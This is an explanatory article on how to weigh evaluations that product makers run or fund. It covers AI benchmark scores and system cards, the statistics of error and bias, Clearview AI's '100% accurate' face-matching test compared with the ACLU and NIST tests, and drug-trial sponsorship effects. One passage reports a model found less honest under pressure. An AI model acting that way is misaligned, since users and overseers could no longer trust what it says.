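# Detecting and discounting developer-commissioned evaluations of AI systems

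## What is a developer-commissioned evaluation?

A developer-commissioned evaluation is a performance test that a product's maker ran, paid for, or had the power to shape or withhold. In an independent evaluation, the maker does not control the test's design, its conduct, or the publication of its results. Few people who buy, regulate or write about a product can test it themselves, so they rely on published results, such as a drug company's trial findings, an AI lab's table of scores, or the report in which the face-recognition company Clearview AI called its matching "100% accurate".

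AI benchmark scores often come from only one source. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. That party was sometimes the model's developer and sometimes an outside tester, but in both cases readers had no one else's score to check it against.

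### Four arrangements

The developer can run the test itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is typical. It was published on the day of release and contains more than 200 pages of results, mostly from tests the company ran in-house.

The maker can also pay outsiders to run the test, as a drug manufacturer does when it hires a research firm to conduct a trial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside testing of the leading AI companies typically happens because the company opted into it or commissioned and paid for it, and argues that the company controls the terms in both cases. People in the field often distinguish between first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent) evaluation,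 as *FLARE-AI* (2026) does.

A developer's involvement is harder to spot when the benchmark it funds carries another organization's name. The research group Epoch AI built and runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI, whose own models are tested on the benchmark, commissioned its 300 core problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, so OpenAI cannot suppress a poor score. But OpenAI owns the problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI set aside as a check.

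Finally, outsiders can test a product without the maker's involvement. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So the same group can take a maker's money for one project and not for the next, which is why it makes more sense to ask whether a test is independent than whether a tester is. NIST, the US standards agency, offers a variant in which makers volunteer their models and the agency tests them on data it keeps hidden.

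An organisation can also take part in a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents that the paper describes, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks and translated test data, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model.

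Even an evaluator who is independent of the developer may need its cooperation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch.

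### Why makers test their own products

A developer's test of its own system can still be legitimate. Thorough evaluation takes time, money and privileged information (data, logs, access to the model), and Kalkar and colleagues note that the leading developers hold most of that information. Outside testing was still limited in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described third-party assessment as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Most outside evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs.

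Makers also have a duty to know what they are selling, and it would be irresponsible to release a drug or a model untested. Drug regulators expect the manufacturer to provide the trial evidence. Anthropic assesses its models' risks under a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it engages outside evaluators as part of that framework. The maker's own testing can be enough for low-stakes uses. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a model may warrant outside verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

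Developers also publish unfavorable results about their own models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often when the request came in a single message.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) grants that several AI companies' self-evaluations are sophisticated and transparent, but rejects them as a basis for trust, arguing that companies cannot audit their own financial statements either. This seems right about credibility, but a careful in-house test may still be accurate. A reader needs something besides the developer's word to tell it from a careless or slanted one, and can start by checking exactly what the developer measured.

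### What a performance claim depends on

A score of 85% describes how a system performed in a particular set-up, and changing any part of that set-up can change the score.

Readers of an evaluation first need to know which version of the system was tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safety filters, and an older, weaker model answers the requests that those filters catch. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Mythos and 84.3% for Fable. The higher score doesn't describe the product that a Fable buyer gets. Updates and new uses raise the same problem, so Kalkar and colleagues would tie every finding to the version and setting that the evaluators examined.

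The test set is the collection of cases on which the system is scored. Reuel and colleagues show how a headline such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is based on one subset of one benchmark in the MATH family. The scoring rule matters as much as the test set. When the testing firm Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it let other Claude models take over any task that Fable refused. On the benchmark SRE Bench, they took over 195 of 262 tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the score as 22.90% with that help, and as 10.69% if every task with help counts as a failure. Both scores are correct, but the first measures what a customer gets with the fallback switched on, and the second measures what Fable 5.1 does alone.

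Many systems produce a score rather than an answer, and somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the output counts as a match, an alert or a "yes". Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Tests of language models use a harness, either instead of a threshold or alongside one. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which sets its tools, its memory and how its answers are collected. The harness in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lets a model run Python code, ends the session at 1,000,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and awards one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Without Python, the same questions would make a different test.

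The number of attempts is easy to overlook. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time on a single try will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 83% of the time, since the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or roughly 17%.

A claim to be better also needs a comparator, such as a rival product, an older version or a human group. Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from their own published results or from public leaderboards, so adjacent scores in its tables may come from different test harnesses. An average also depends on who is tested, and it can hide poor results for some of them. A face matcher that is right 99% of the time for nine-tenths of the people in a test and 59% of the time for the rest will average 95%.

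Published results tend to leave these details out. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the model's developer and an outside party had reported a score. They checked each record for the basic settings needed to rerun the test. On average, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of these settings, while the developers' records contained none.

### False positives and false negatives

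"Accuracy" usually means the share of all cases that a system got right, which can be very misleading when what the system looks for is rare. For example, software might check 1,000 medical scans for a tumour that 20 of the patients have.

| | Software flags the scan | Software passes the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No tumour | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

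The software got 10 + 970 = 980 scans right, so its accuracy is 98%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives (scans with a tumour) that a system misses, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (scans without a tumour) that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 980, or about 1%. A maker could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a product that misses half the tumours.

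A program that flagged no patients would also score 98%, because it would be right about the 980 healthy patients and wrong about only the 20 sick ones.

### Random error, bias and unreliable tests

A measured figure can differ from the true value for two reasons. One is random error, which comes from chance in which cases end up in the test. If the software really misses half of all tumours, a test with 20 tumours could by chance give a miss rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, while a test with 2,000 would give one between about 48% and 52%. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so using a hundred times as many cases cuts it to a tenth.

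Bias is an error that pushes the result the same way each time, and a larger test does not reduce it. If the maker took all its scans from one hospital with unusually good machines, the software might miss 20% of tumours there and 50% everywhere else. Another 2,000 scans from that hospital would give 20% again, with a smaller margin of error, but that figure would still be wrong for other hospitals.

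Published margins of error generally cover only random variation. Vals AI reports a margin of 2.60 points for Fable 5.1's score of 22.90% on SRE Bench, but the choice of scoring rule changes that score by 12 points. NIST has published a method that in many cases measures random variation more precisely, with data from 22 models on three benchmarks, but no such method can correct faulty questions. If a problem's stored answer is wrong, a model that solves it correctly loses the point on every run. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems.

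That fault may well have lowered scores, including OpenAI's, so bias need not favour whoever paid. Bias also need not involve dishonesty. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI developers can submit to a benchmark as many times as they like, or report only some of their results, often without breaking any current norm of the field.

A test is unreliable, in the sense used here, if a good product and a bad one would get much the same result. Statisticians often use the word for a test that gives different answers when repeated, but a test can repeat perfectly and still be unreliable in our sense. Accuracy is an unreliable test of the tumour software because the program that flags nothing also scores 98%. The false negative rate on the same scans distinguishes the two much better, since it is 50% for the software and 100% for the useless program.

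The strength of a published result as evidence is the chance that a good product would produce it divided by the chance that a poor one would. Multiplying a reader's earlier odds that the product is good by this ratio gives the new odds. If a reader starts at even odds, and a good product would reach the published score nine times in ten but a poor one only once in ten, the ratio is 9 and the reader's confidence that the product is good should rise from 50% to 90%. If the test is so easy, or the maker so free to choose what to publish, that a poor product would reach that score eight times in ten, the ratio is 1.125 and confidence should rise only to about 53%. A reader who learns that a test was unreliable should therefore return to roughly what they believed before seeing it, because the unreliability is no reason to think the product is bad.

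## What did Clearview's accuracy test show, and what did later tests find?

Clearview AI sells police forces a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photo, and the software returns matching images that the company has collected from social media and other public websites, with a link to each source. In October 2019 three people signed a short report that rated the system "100% accurate". Their test was weak evidence for the product because it left out the error most likely to harm an innocent person. Clearview's algorithm still did well when NIST began testing it two years later.

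### The October 2019 test

*Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) describes searches for 834 American legislators: the 535 members of Congress and 299 members of the California and Texas legislatures. An automated process submitted a publicly available headshot of each legislator to Clearview, which compared it with all 2.8 billion images in its database. The three panelists then judged whether the two top-ranked matches for each legislator showed the right person, either by eye, by checking the web page that the matched photo came from, or both. Some of those pages had disappeared, and in some cases the panel used a stored copy.

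The panel found no incorrect matches. One Texas representative's results included arrest photos, but police had in fact arrested that representative. The panel concluded that Clearview had produced "instant and accurate matches for every photo image in the test", and that its accuracy was "consistent across all racial & demographic groups".

Clearview used the report in its marketing. BuzzFeed News reporters Haskins and Mac found it in the company's pitch to the North Miami Police Department, and Clearview's website repeated the 100% figure. In May 2020 the company's lawyer enclosed the report in a reply to Senator Edward Markey (Ekeland, 2020).

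### The ACLU test that it copied

The panel wrote that it had used "the same basic methodology" as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that opposes police use of face recognition. In 2018 the ACLU had tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the group used Rekognition to search 25,000 publicly available arrest photos for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members (5.2%), including Senator Markey, to other people's arrest photos.

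Snow also reported that people of color made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. That works out to roughly 11 false matches among 107 people of color (10%) and 17 among the other 428 members (4%).

Amazon objected that the ACLU had left Rekognition's confidence threshold, the minimum score for a possible match to count, at the default of 80%. An Amazon spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99%. He also said that when Amazon reran the test against a database 30 times larger, the misidentification rate dropped to zero.

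The ACLU replied that Rekognition had the same 80% default for every user, and that Amazon made no effort to ask what they were using it for. It added that Amazon's website showed 80% as the setting for verifying users by their faces. The ACLU also said that an independent expert had verified its results, and that a sheriff's department in Oregon was searching mugshots in much the same way.

Both tests reflected real ways a police force might use Rekognition. The ACLU used the default settings, while Amazon used the settings it recommends. Neither result is Rekognition's general false positive rate, because that rate changes with the threshold. Amazon's result of zero false positives also doesn't show how many genuine matches would be lost at a stricter setting.

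### What Clearview's test could not detect

A face search can fail to find someone who is in the database, or it can return a stranger. NIST measures these errors with separate sets of searches, according to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). For the false negative rate, NIST searches for people whose photos are in the database and counts how often the system misses them. For the false positive rate, it searches for people who are not in the database and counts how often the system returns anyone.

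The ACLU's test measured false positives, because few members of Congress have a mugshot and the correct result was nearly always no match. Clearview's panel instead searched a database drawn from the public web, where legislators appear in official portraits, campaign pages and press photos. With that database, a correct match was almost always available, so the panel's test measured misses instead of false positives.

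Suppose a face-matching system has no threshold and always returns the two most similar faces. If it ranks faces well, it would score 100% on the panel's test. But it would also return two strangers whenever someone searched for a person who was not in the database, so its false positive rate would be 100%. The panel's test cannot be used to distinguish this system from one that correctly returns nothing in those searches. The difference matters a great deal to the police, because the person in a crime-scene image may have no photo online, and any face the software returns will then be the wrong person's.

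Clearview could probably have run the missing test, since Ekeland's letter mentions that the company had processed thousands of requests that year to opt out of its search results or be deleted from them. If it had removed the 834 legislators in the same way and repeated the searches, any match would have been false, and the panel could have counted the errors.

Judging only the top two matches made the test even easier. Both can be correct for a politician with many photos online, even if the third and fourth matches are strangers. If a private citizen has only one photo online, any second match would be a stranger.

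The submitted photos were also easy to match. A legislator's headshot is usually sharp, well lit and taken from the front, while an investigator may have only a frame from a security camera. Lippman and colleagues do not say whether the headshots they submitted were already in the database. Both the headshots and the database came from public sources, so many of the searches may have matched a picture with a copy of itself, which software that only detects duplicate images could also do.

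The panel's way of checking matches also had a weakness. When a search of billions of images returns the wrong person, that person is likely to be a close lookalike, which is the hardest kind of error to catch by eye. Checking the name on the source page is safer, but the panel does not report how often it did so or how many matches it reviewed (at most 1,668). This probably mattered little for well-known politicians but would matter much more in a test of ordinary people.

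The panel noted that Clearview's users cannot choose a confidence level, which is "fixed at 99.6%". That figure cannot be compared directly with Amazon's 80% and 95% because, as NIST warns, each developer defines its own scoring range. NIST also warns against reading the scores as probabilities of a match. For an algorithm that Clearview submitted in 2024, NIST found that a threshold of about 0.46 was enough to hold false positives to one in 1,000 searches for men aged 30 to 45. Readers would need a measured error rate to know how often the system wrongly matches someone to a stranger at the 99.6% setting.

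### What 834 searches without an error can establish

Even for the people it did cover, a test with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If each search has the same chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that *n* searches all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

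(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n* (the rule of three). With 834 searches, the limit is about 0.36%, or one error in roughly 280 searches. A perfect score in this test does not distinguish 100% accuracy from 99.85%, the figure Clearview later announced from a NIST test. A system that finds the right person 99.85% of the time would get through 834 searches without a miss about 29% of the time.

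The limit gets much looser for smaller groups.

| Searches, all without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 834 | 0.36% |
| 107 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% |

Lippman and colleagues claim consistent accuracy across all racial and demographic groups, but they do not say how many people they tested from each group or how they assigned people to groups. If people of color still made up about 20% of Congress in 2019, the congressional part of the test included about 107 of them in total, across all minority groups. If a group had 50 people in the test, the results could not rule out a 5% error rate for that group, even if the rate for everyone else was close to zero. The test also included no children, although Clearview advertises its role in finding abducted children.

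These limits apply only to people like those in the test, who were adults with many pictures online and were searched for with a clean portrait. The test included few if any searches for people absent from the database, so the result sets practically no limit on how often Clearview would have matched them to a stranger.

### The panel and its critics

The report's cover has the words "Conducted Independently By" above the three names. Jonathan Lippman was chief judge of New York State from 2009 to 2015. Nicholas Cassimatis is an AI researcher who taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, sold a language-software company to Yahoo and led Samsung's AI research in North America. Aaron Renn writes about cities and economic development, and previously worked in technology consulting, where he directed the testing of several software systems. Their biographies show relevant experience with evidence,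 AI and software, but none mentions face recognition. A specialist in biometric testing would probably have asked for searches for people not in the database, the standard way to measure false positives.

Lippman and colleagues do not explain who chose the panel, whether anyone paid it, who picked the photos or who ran the searches. Haskins and Mac reported some of these details. Lippman told them that Richard Schwartz, a Clearview cofounder he had known for years, had introduced him to the company. Cassimatis had met its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, through a mutual friend. Both said they were not paid. Renn did not reply, but Ton-That had previously said that he met Schwartz at an event at the Manhattan Institute, the think tank where Renn was a senior fellow.

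Ton-That told the reporters that "we applied their test and methodology to our own technology", which makes the exercise a developer-commissioned evaluation, whether or not anyone was paid. Earlier, in the summer of 2019, Clearview had told police in Atlanta that its software was 98.6% accurate on MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark with a million faces. The company later acknowledged that neither the university nor any third party had verified this figure, and it declined to show the reporters the results.

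The ACLU wrote in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn't Make Your Face Surveillance Product* (2020) that Clearview's test "couldn't be more different" from the ACLU's own. The ACLU asked how often the system would return a false match for a person whose photo was not in the database, and whether the errors would be worse for people of color. It added that poor lighting and image quality make face recognition less accurate in real use. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the group's name from its website in January 2020 but continued to cite an independent panel of experts.

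Adam Harvey, who researches face recognition and privacy, told Haskins and Mac that the document did not contain enough information to validate its claim. Liz O'Sullivan, technology director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told them that 834 lawmakers do not represent all people or ethnicities. She also thought that the ACLU's method, though effective at exposing a flaw, was by no means sufficient for assessing a commercial product. Clearview would therefore have needed a better test even if it had copied the ACLU's exactly.

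Ton-That answered that the test covered every demographic group in the general population and was harder than the ACLU's because the database was over 100,000 times larger. He was partly right about size, since 2.8 billion images include many more strangers who might outrank the right person than 25,000 do. But the larger database also held many more pictures of the legislators, which made them easier to find. A larger database makes it more likely that a person who is not in it will resemble someone who is, and the panel's searches were not designed to measure that risk. Covering every demographic group is weak evidence of accuracy across groups, because some may have contained only a handful of people.

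The ACLU wanted Clearview to shut down, and said that the company's technology would end privacy whether or not it was accurate. Its main technical objection is nonetheless correct, and readers can check it against the panel's description of the test.

### What NIST found

In October 2021, Clearview first submitted an algorithm to NIST, which does not share its test photos with developers. This was the company's first third-party test, and it came more than two years after police had started using the app, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* (2021).

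That first submission was to NIST's one-to-one test, in which an algorithm decides whether two photos show the same person. In its own press release about NIST's measurements, Clearview AI (2021) announced that it had matched 99.81% of visa photos, 99.76% of mugshots and 99.42% of border-crossing photos, with accuracy above 99% in all demographic groups. The company also claimed to rank in the world's top five for each type of photo, but Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* put the mugshot result 11th.

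Clearview's police product searches for one face among billions, and critics noticed that the company had entered the wrong test, a one-to-one test that compares two photos. Ton-That told Biometric Update that when the company started the process, NIST required developers to pass the one-to-one test before entering the one-to-many test. NIST (2019) confirms this rule. He also said that only the one-to-one test broke down results by race.

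The one-to-many results followed in November 2021, in two versions. In investigation mode, the algorithm ranks the faces in a database by similarity, and NIST counts how often the right person comes first. In identification mode, the right person must also score above a strict threshold, as would be necessary in a system that opens doors without a human check. Clearview AI (2021) reported that in investigation mode it matched 99.85% of mugshots against a database of 12 million and ranked in the top ten of 328 algorithms in every category. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* confirms that these were its strongest results. The Times, as quoted in Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021), reported that it did less well in the version that simulates access to buildings.

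Clearview submitted a newer algorithm in June 2024. The table gives its miss rates from the one-to-many report card as it appeared on NIST's site in March 2026. All searches were against a database of 1.6 million people. For the identification column, NIST set the threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people not in the database would produce a false match.

| Type of photo | Investigation: right person not ranked first | Rank | Identification: right person missed at the threshold | Rank |
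|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot, frontal | 0.08% | 66th of 547 | 0.23% | 84th of 547 |
| Mugshot, webcam | 0.74% | 66th of 509 | 1.70% | 72nd of 507 |
| Mugshot, profile | 4.42% | 20th of 478 | 12.87% | 40th of 477 |
| Visa and border photos | 0.12% | 20th of 429 | 0.64% | 59th of 428 |
| Visa and kiosk photos | 4.91% | 58th of 380 | 6.61% | 31st of 380 |

These are good results, even though a rank of 66th is well below the top ten. On frontal mugshots, the best algorithm missed 0.04% of searches, and Clearview missed only four more in every 10,000. The gap is wider in identification mode, where the leader missed 4.60% of profile photos and Clearview missed 12.87%. The ranks also change as companies submit new algorithms. A competitor, Idemia, has since announced first place in most of the one-to-many scenarios, according to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST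 test results*.

The report card also shows differences between groups that a general claim of consistency would hide. At a single threshold, the false positive rate ranged from 0.06% in one group of people of the same age and sex to 1.33% in another, a 22-fold difference.

### Why good NIST results do not rescue the 2019 test

Techdirt, a critic of Clearview, wrote that the November 2021 results vindicated Ton-That's claim to have one of the best algorithms in the business. That seems fair as far as the ranking goes, but it doesn't show that the 2019 test was sound. Each legislator had many photos online, and the algorithm needed to find only two of them, so a considerably weaker algorithm could also have passed. The panel's report gave readers in 2019 little more reason to trust Clearview than they had before, and they would have been right to wait for better evidence. NIST also found that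 the algorithm makes mistakes, so it is not "100% accurate".

NIST may not have tested the same software as the panel. In 2021 Ton-That said Clearview was still "in the process of rolling out the algorithm tested by NIST", so some police users may not have had it yet. There is no evidence that the panel had used this version two years earlier.

The results also do not measure how well police searches work. In NIST's investigation mode, the right person is always in the database, just as the legislators were in 2019. The mode has no threshold, so the algorithm returns 50 faces for every search, including searches for people who are not in the database. NIST considers this suitable for police investigations because human reviewers are supposed to examine the candidates. Protection against a false match therefore depends on the reviewing officer, whom NIST does not test. The review can be hard.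 In its 2019 report, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, an algorithm's scores could not separate true matches from false ones and a person had to decide.

NIST does measure false positives in its other mode, but those rates depend on who is in the database. The agency cautions that its demographic figures for false positives do not apply to other photo collections. Clearview's collection had passed 10 billion images by late 2021, more than 800 times the 12 million in the NIST search that the company advertised. It contains photos people have posted online rather than official portraits.

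The photos that police submit differ as well. Clearview's algorithm missed about 55 times as many people in profile mugshots as in frontal ones, and even a profile mugshot shows a person standing still in front of a camera. For surveillance images of people who are not cooperating, accuracy is "much lower and more difficult to measure", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Grother, who works on NIST's face-recognition tests, has also suggested that low-quality images may cause false positives.

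To test police use, researchers would search Clearview's live database with images from real investigations, at the setting officers use, and include people who have no photo in the database. They would then count how many wrong people the software returned and how many of those an officer accepted as a match.

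## How much does drug-company funding change trial results?

The Clearview case alone cannot show how much a maker's involvement usually changes a result. Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have tested many drugs both with and without the manufacturer's money. Companies also pay for much of the research doctors rely on. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that 68% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry funding, and that 47% involved analysts from industry.

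On average, published trials favor the sponsor's drug. The size of the effect is disputed, and some careful studies found none. The biggest cause researchers could measure was companies leaving unfavorable trials unpublished.

### What a methods checklist misses

The usual reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It pooled 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still cites its figures.

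Sponsored studies found that the product worked 1.27 times as often as independently funded studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favored the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. Only four papers had usable data on harms, and the confidence interval for that ratio, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support a conclusion.

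Cochrane also compared the studies' methods using the standard checks for risk of bias. Sponsored studies did no worse on random assignment, hiding the next assignment from the staff who enrolled patients, follow-up, or selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which keeps people in the trial from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks could not explain the industry bias they had found.

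This makes sense because the checks assess how researchers ran and wrote up a particular trial. A company can run every trial properly and still mislead readers if it publishes only the trials that favor its drug, or if it always compares the drug with a weak treatment. A sponsored trial may therefore get full marks on a methods checklist and still lead readers to overestimate the drug.

Lundh, Boutron and colleagues say in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* that reviewers had little guidance on what to do about this. Reviewers using their tool decide whether a trial's funders or researchers give cause for "notable concern", and separately judge how good the information behind that decision is.

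An important weakness of the 2017 review is that it did not compare sponsored trials with otherwise similar unsponsored ones. Companies may fund trials of the drugs most likely to work, in which case sponsored trials would have better results even if nobody had biased them.

### The same drugs under different funders

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), Tamar Oostrom, an economist at Ohio State University, compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Drug A's true advantage over drug B should be the same whoever pays for the trial. If A's measured advantage is larger when A's maker is involved, and the trials are otherwise comparable, the difference is a sponsorship effect.

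The final manuscript, from February 2024, covers 509 published randomized, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients assigned to the same treatment). Oostrom counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of its authors, supplied the data through company documents, or appeared in the authors' declarations of interest. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the article later that year, with the same conclusions in the abstract.

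Oostrom's opening example is the antidepressant Effexor, which Wyeth introduced in 1993 and then tested against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. These counts alone are weak evidence, because if funding made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to Wyeth about one time in eight.

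Repeating the comparison across many drugs gives a firmer answer. The table shows the share of patients who responded to treatment, meaning their depression score fell by at least half, usually over about eight weeks. It includes only trials that tested exactly the two treatments named, so it covers fewer Effexor trials than the count above. The figures are from Oostrom's online appendix to the same article.

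| First treatment vs second | First drug sponsored | First drug not sponsored | Sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effexor vs Prozac | 68.7% vs 61.3% (7 arms) | 70.4% vs 70.7% (1 arm) | +7.7 points |
| Paxil vs placebo | 46.5% vs 30.5% (29 arms) | 25.0% vs 22.6% (1 arm) | +13.7 points |
| Zoloft vs placebo | 46.0% vs 36.1% (11 arms) | 47.6% vs 43.3% (2 arms) | +5.7 points |
| Zoloft vs Prozac | 55.9% vs 50.5% (4 arms) | 67.3% vs 46.4% (1 arm) | −15.5 points |
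| All five drugs tested against placebo | 47.3% vs 30.2% (51 arms) | 36.6% vs 28.9% (8 arms) | +9.5 points |

The last column is a difference between two differences. For Effexor it is (68.7 − 61.3) − (70.4 − 70.7), or 7.7 points. Subtracting the second treatment's result matters because patients improve more in some trials than in others, whatever they take.

Individual rows are unreliable when one side has only one arm, and Zoloft's result against Prozac shows the opposite effect. But the effect of funding was positive for 31 of the 42 combinations Oostrom could compare this way.

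To use all the data at once, Oostrom fitted this regression:

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + controls + (a separate constant for each drug in each pair) + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. Each drug has a separate constant for each treatment it was compared with, so β reflects only differences between trials of the same pair. The control variables are the year of publication and the rating scale. Efficacy is how much better the drug did than the placebo, or than the least effective arm if there was no placebo.

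The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, was 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27), or 49% of the average lead of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in their trial, on a base of 39%, and 10 points more likely to have a statistically significant lead, on a base of 24%.

That 49% is easy to misread because Oostrom's average includes the placebo arms, whose lead over placebo is zero. In the comparisons with placebo, the sponsorship effect was 0.27 and the average was 0.49. Roughly half of those arms were placebos, so the drugs themselves must have averaged about twice that average. On this reading, sponsorship accounts for about a quarter of a drug's measured lead over placebo. The raw percentages in the table suggest more than half, but they include only eight unsponsored arms.

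The effect held up under several other checks, but it often shrank. It was 0.15 in trials published after the drugs' approval, so lucky early results probably don't explain most of it. It was 0.10 when larger trials counted for more, and the same without the trials from before 1991. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Rivalry between companies seems to increase the effect of funding. Oostrom found an effect of 0.25 when comparing industry trials only with other industry trials, and 0.16 when the comparison included trials without industry money. This may be because a competitor wants the opposite result, while an academic group usually has no stake in either drug.

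### Comparators, doses and patients

A sponsor can make its drug look better by choosing a weak treatment to compare it with. Oostrom found that companies did this. When a drug's maker was involved in a trial, the comparison treatments were 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those used in other trials of the same drug. The main estimate excludes this advantage because it compares only trials with the same comparison treatment.

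When trials compared two widely used antipsychotics, olanzapine and risperidone, each company's drug came out ahead in the trials it sponsored. Olanzapine reduced symptom scores by 3.2 points more than risperidone in one trial sponsored by its maker. Risperidone led by 0.25 points in two trials sponsored by its maker, and by 0.2 in a trial that neither company sponsored. Margins this small could easily be chance, but a doctor who saw only one company's trials would think that company's drug was better.

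Sponsors can also influence a trial's results through the choice of doses and patients. In 2001 a trial backed by Pfizer, the maker of Zoloft, found that the herbal supplement St John's wort did not work for major depression. The researchers criticized earlier, more favorable studies for giving the comparison antidepressants in inadequate doses. Critics replied that the trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help.

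Oostrom therefore tested whether such choices explain the sponsorship effect. Among trials of the same pair, sponsored and unsponsored ones had similar doses, lengths, dropout rates and severity of illness. The sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients. Adjusting for all the recorded features of trials and patients left the effect at 0.16. Comparing only arms with the same dose and similar age, sex and severity gave an effect of 0.19.

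Oostrom also predicted each drug's efficacy from the features of its trial to test whether sponsors had picked features that favored their own drugs. Such choices accounted for 4% of the effect, but the confidence interval ran from −38% to 45%, so trial design could still matter a good deal. The data also don't cover how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

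### Trials that never appeared

Drug regulators' records can show which trial results are missing from the journals. A company that wants approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials of the drug, including the failures. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared the FDA's reviews with the published articles for four newer antidepressants. They also compared the results with those of their 2008 study of 12 older antidepressants.

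| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

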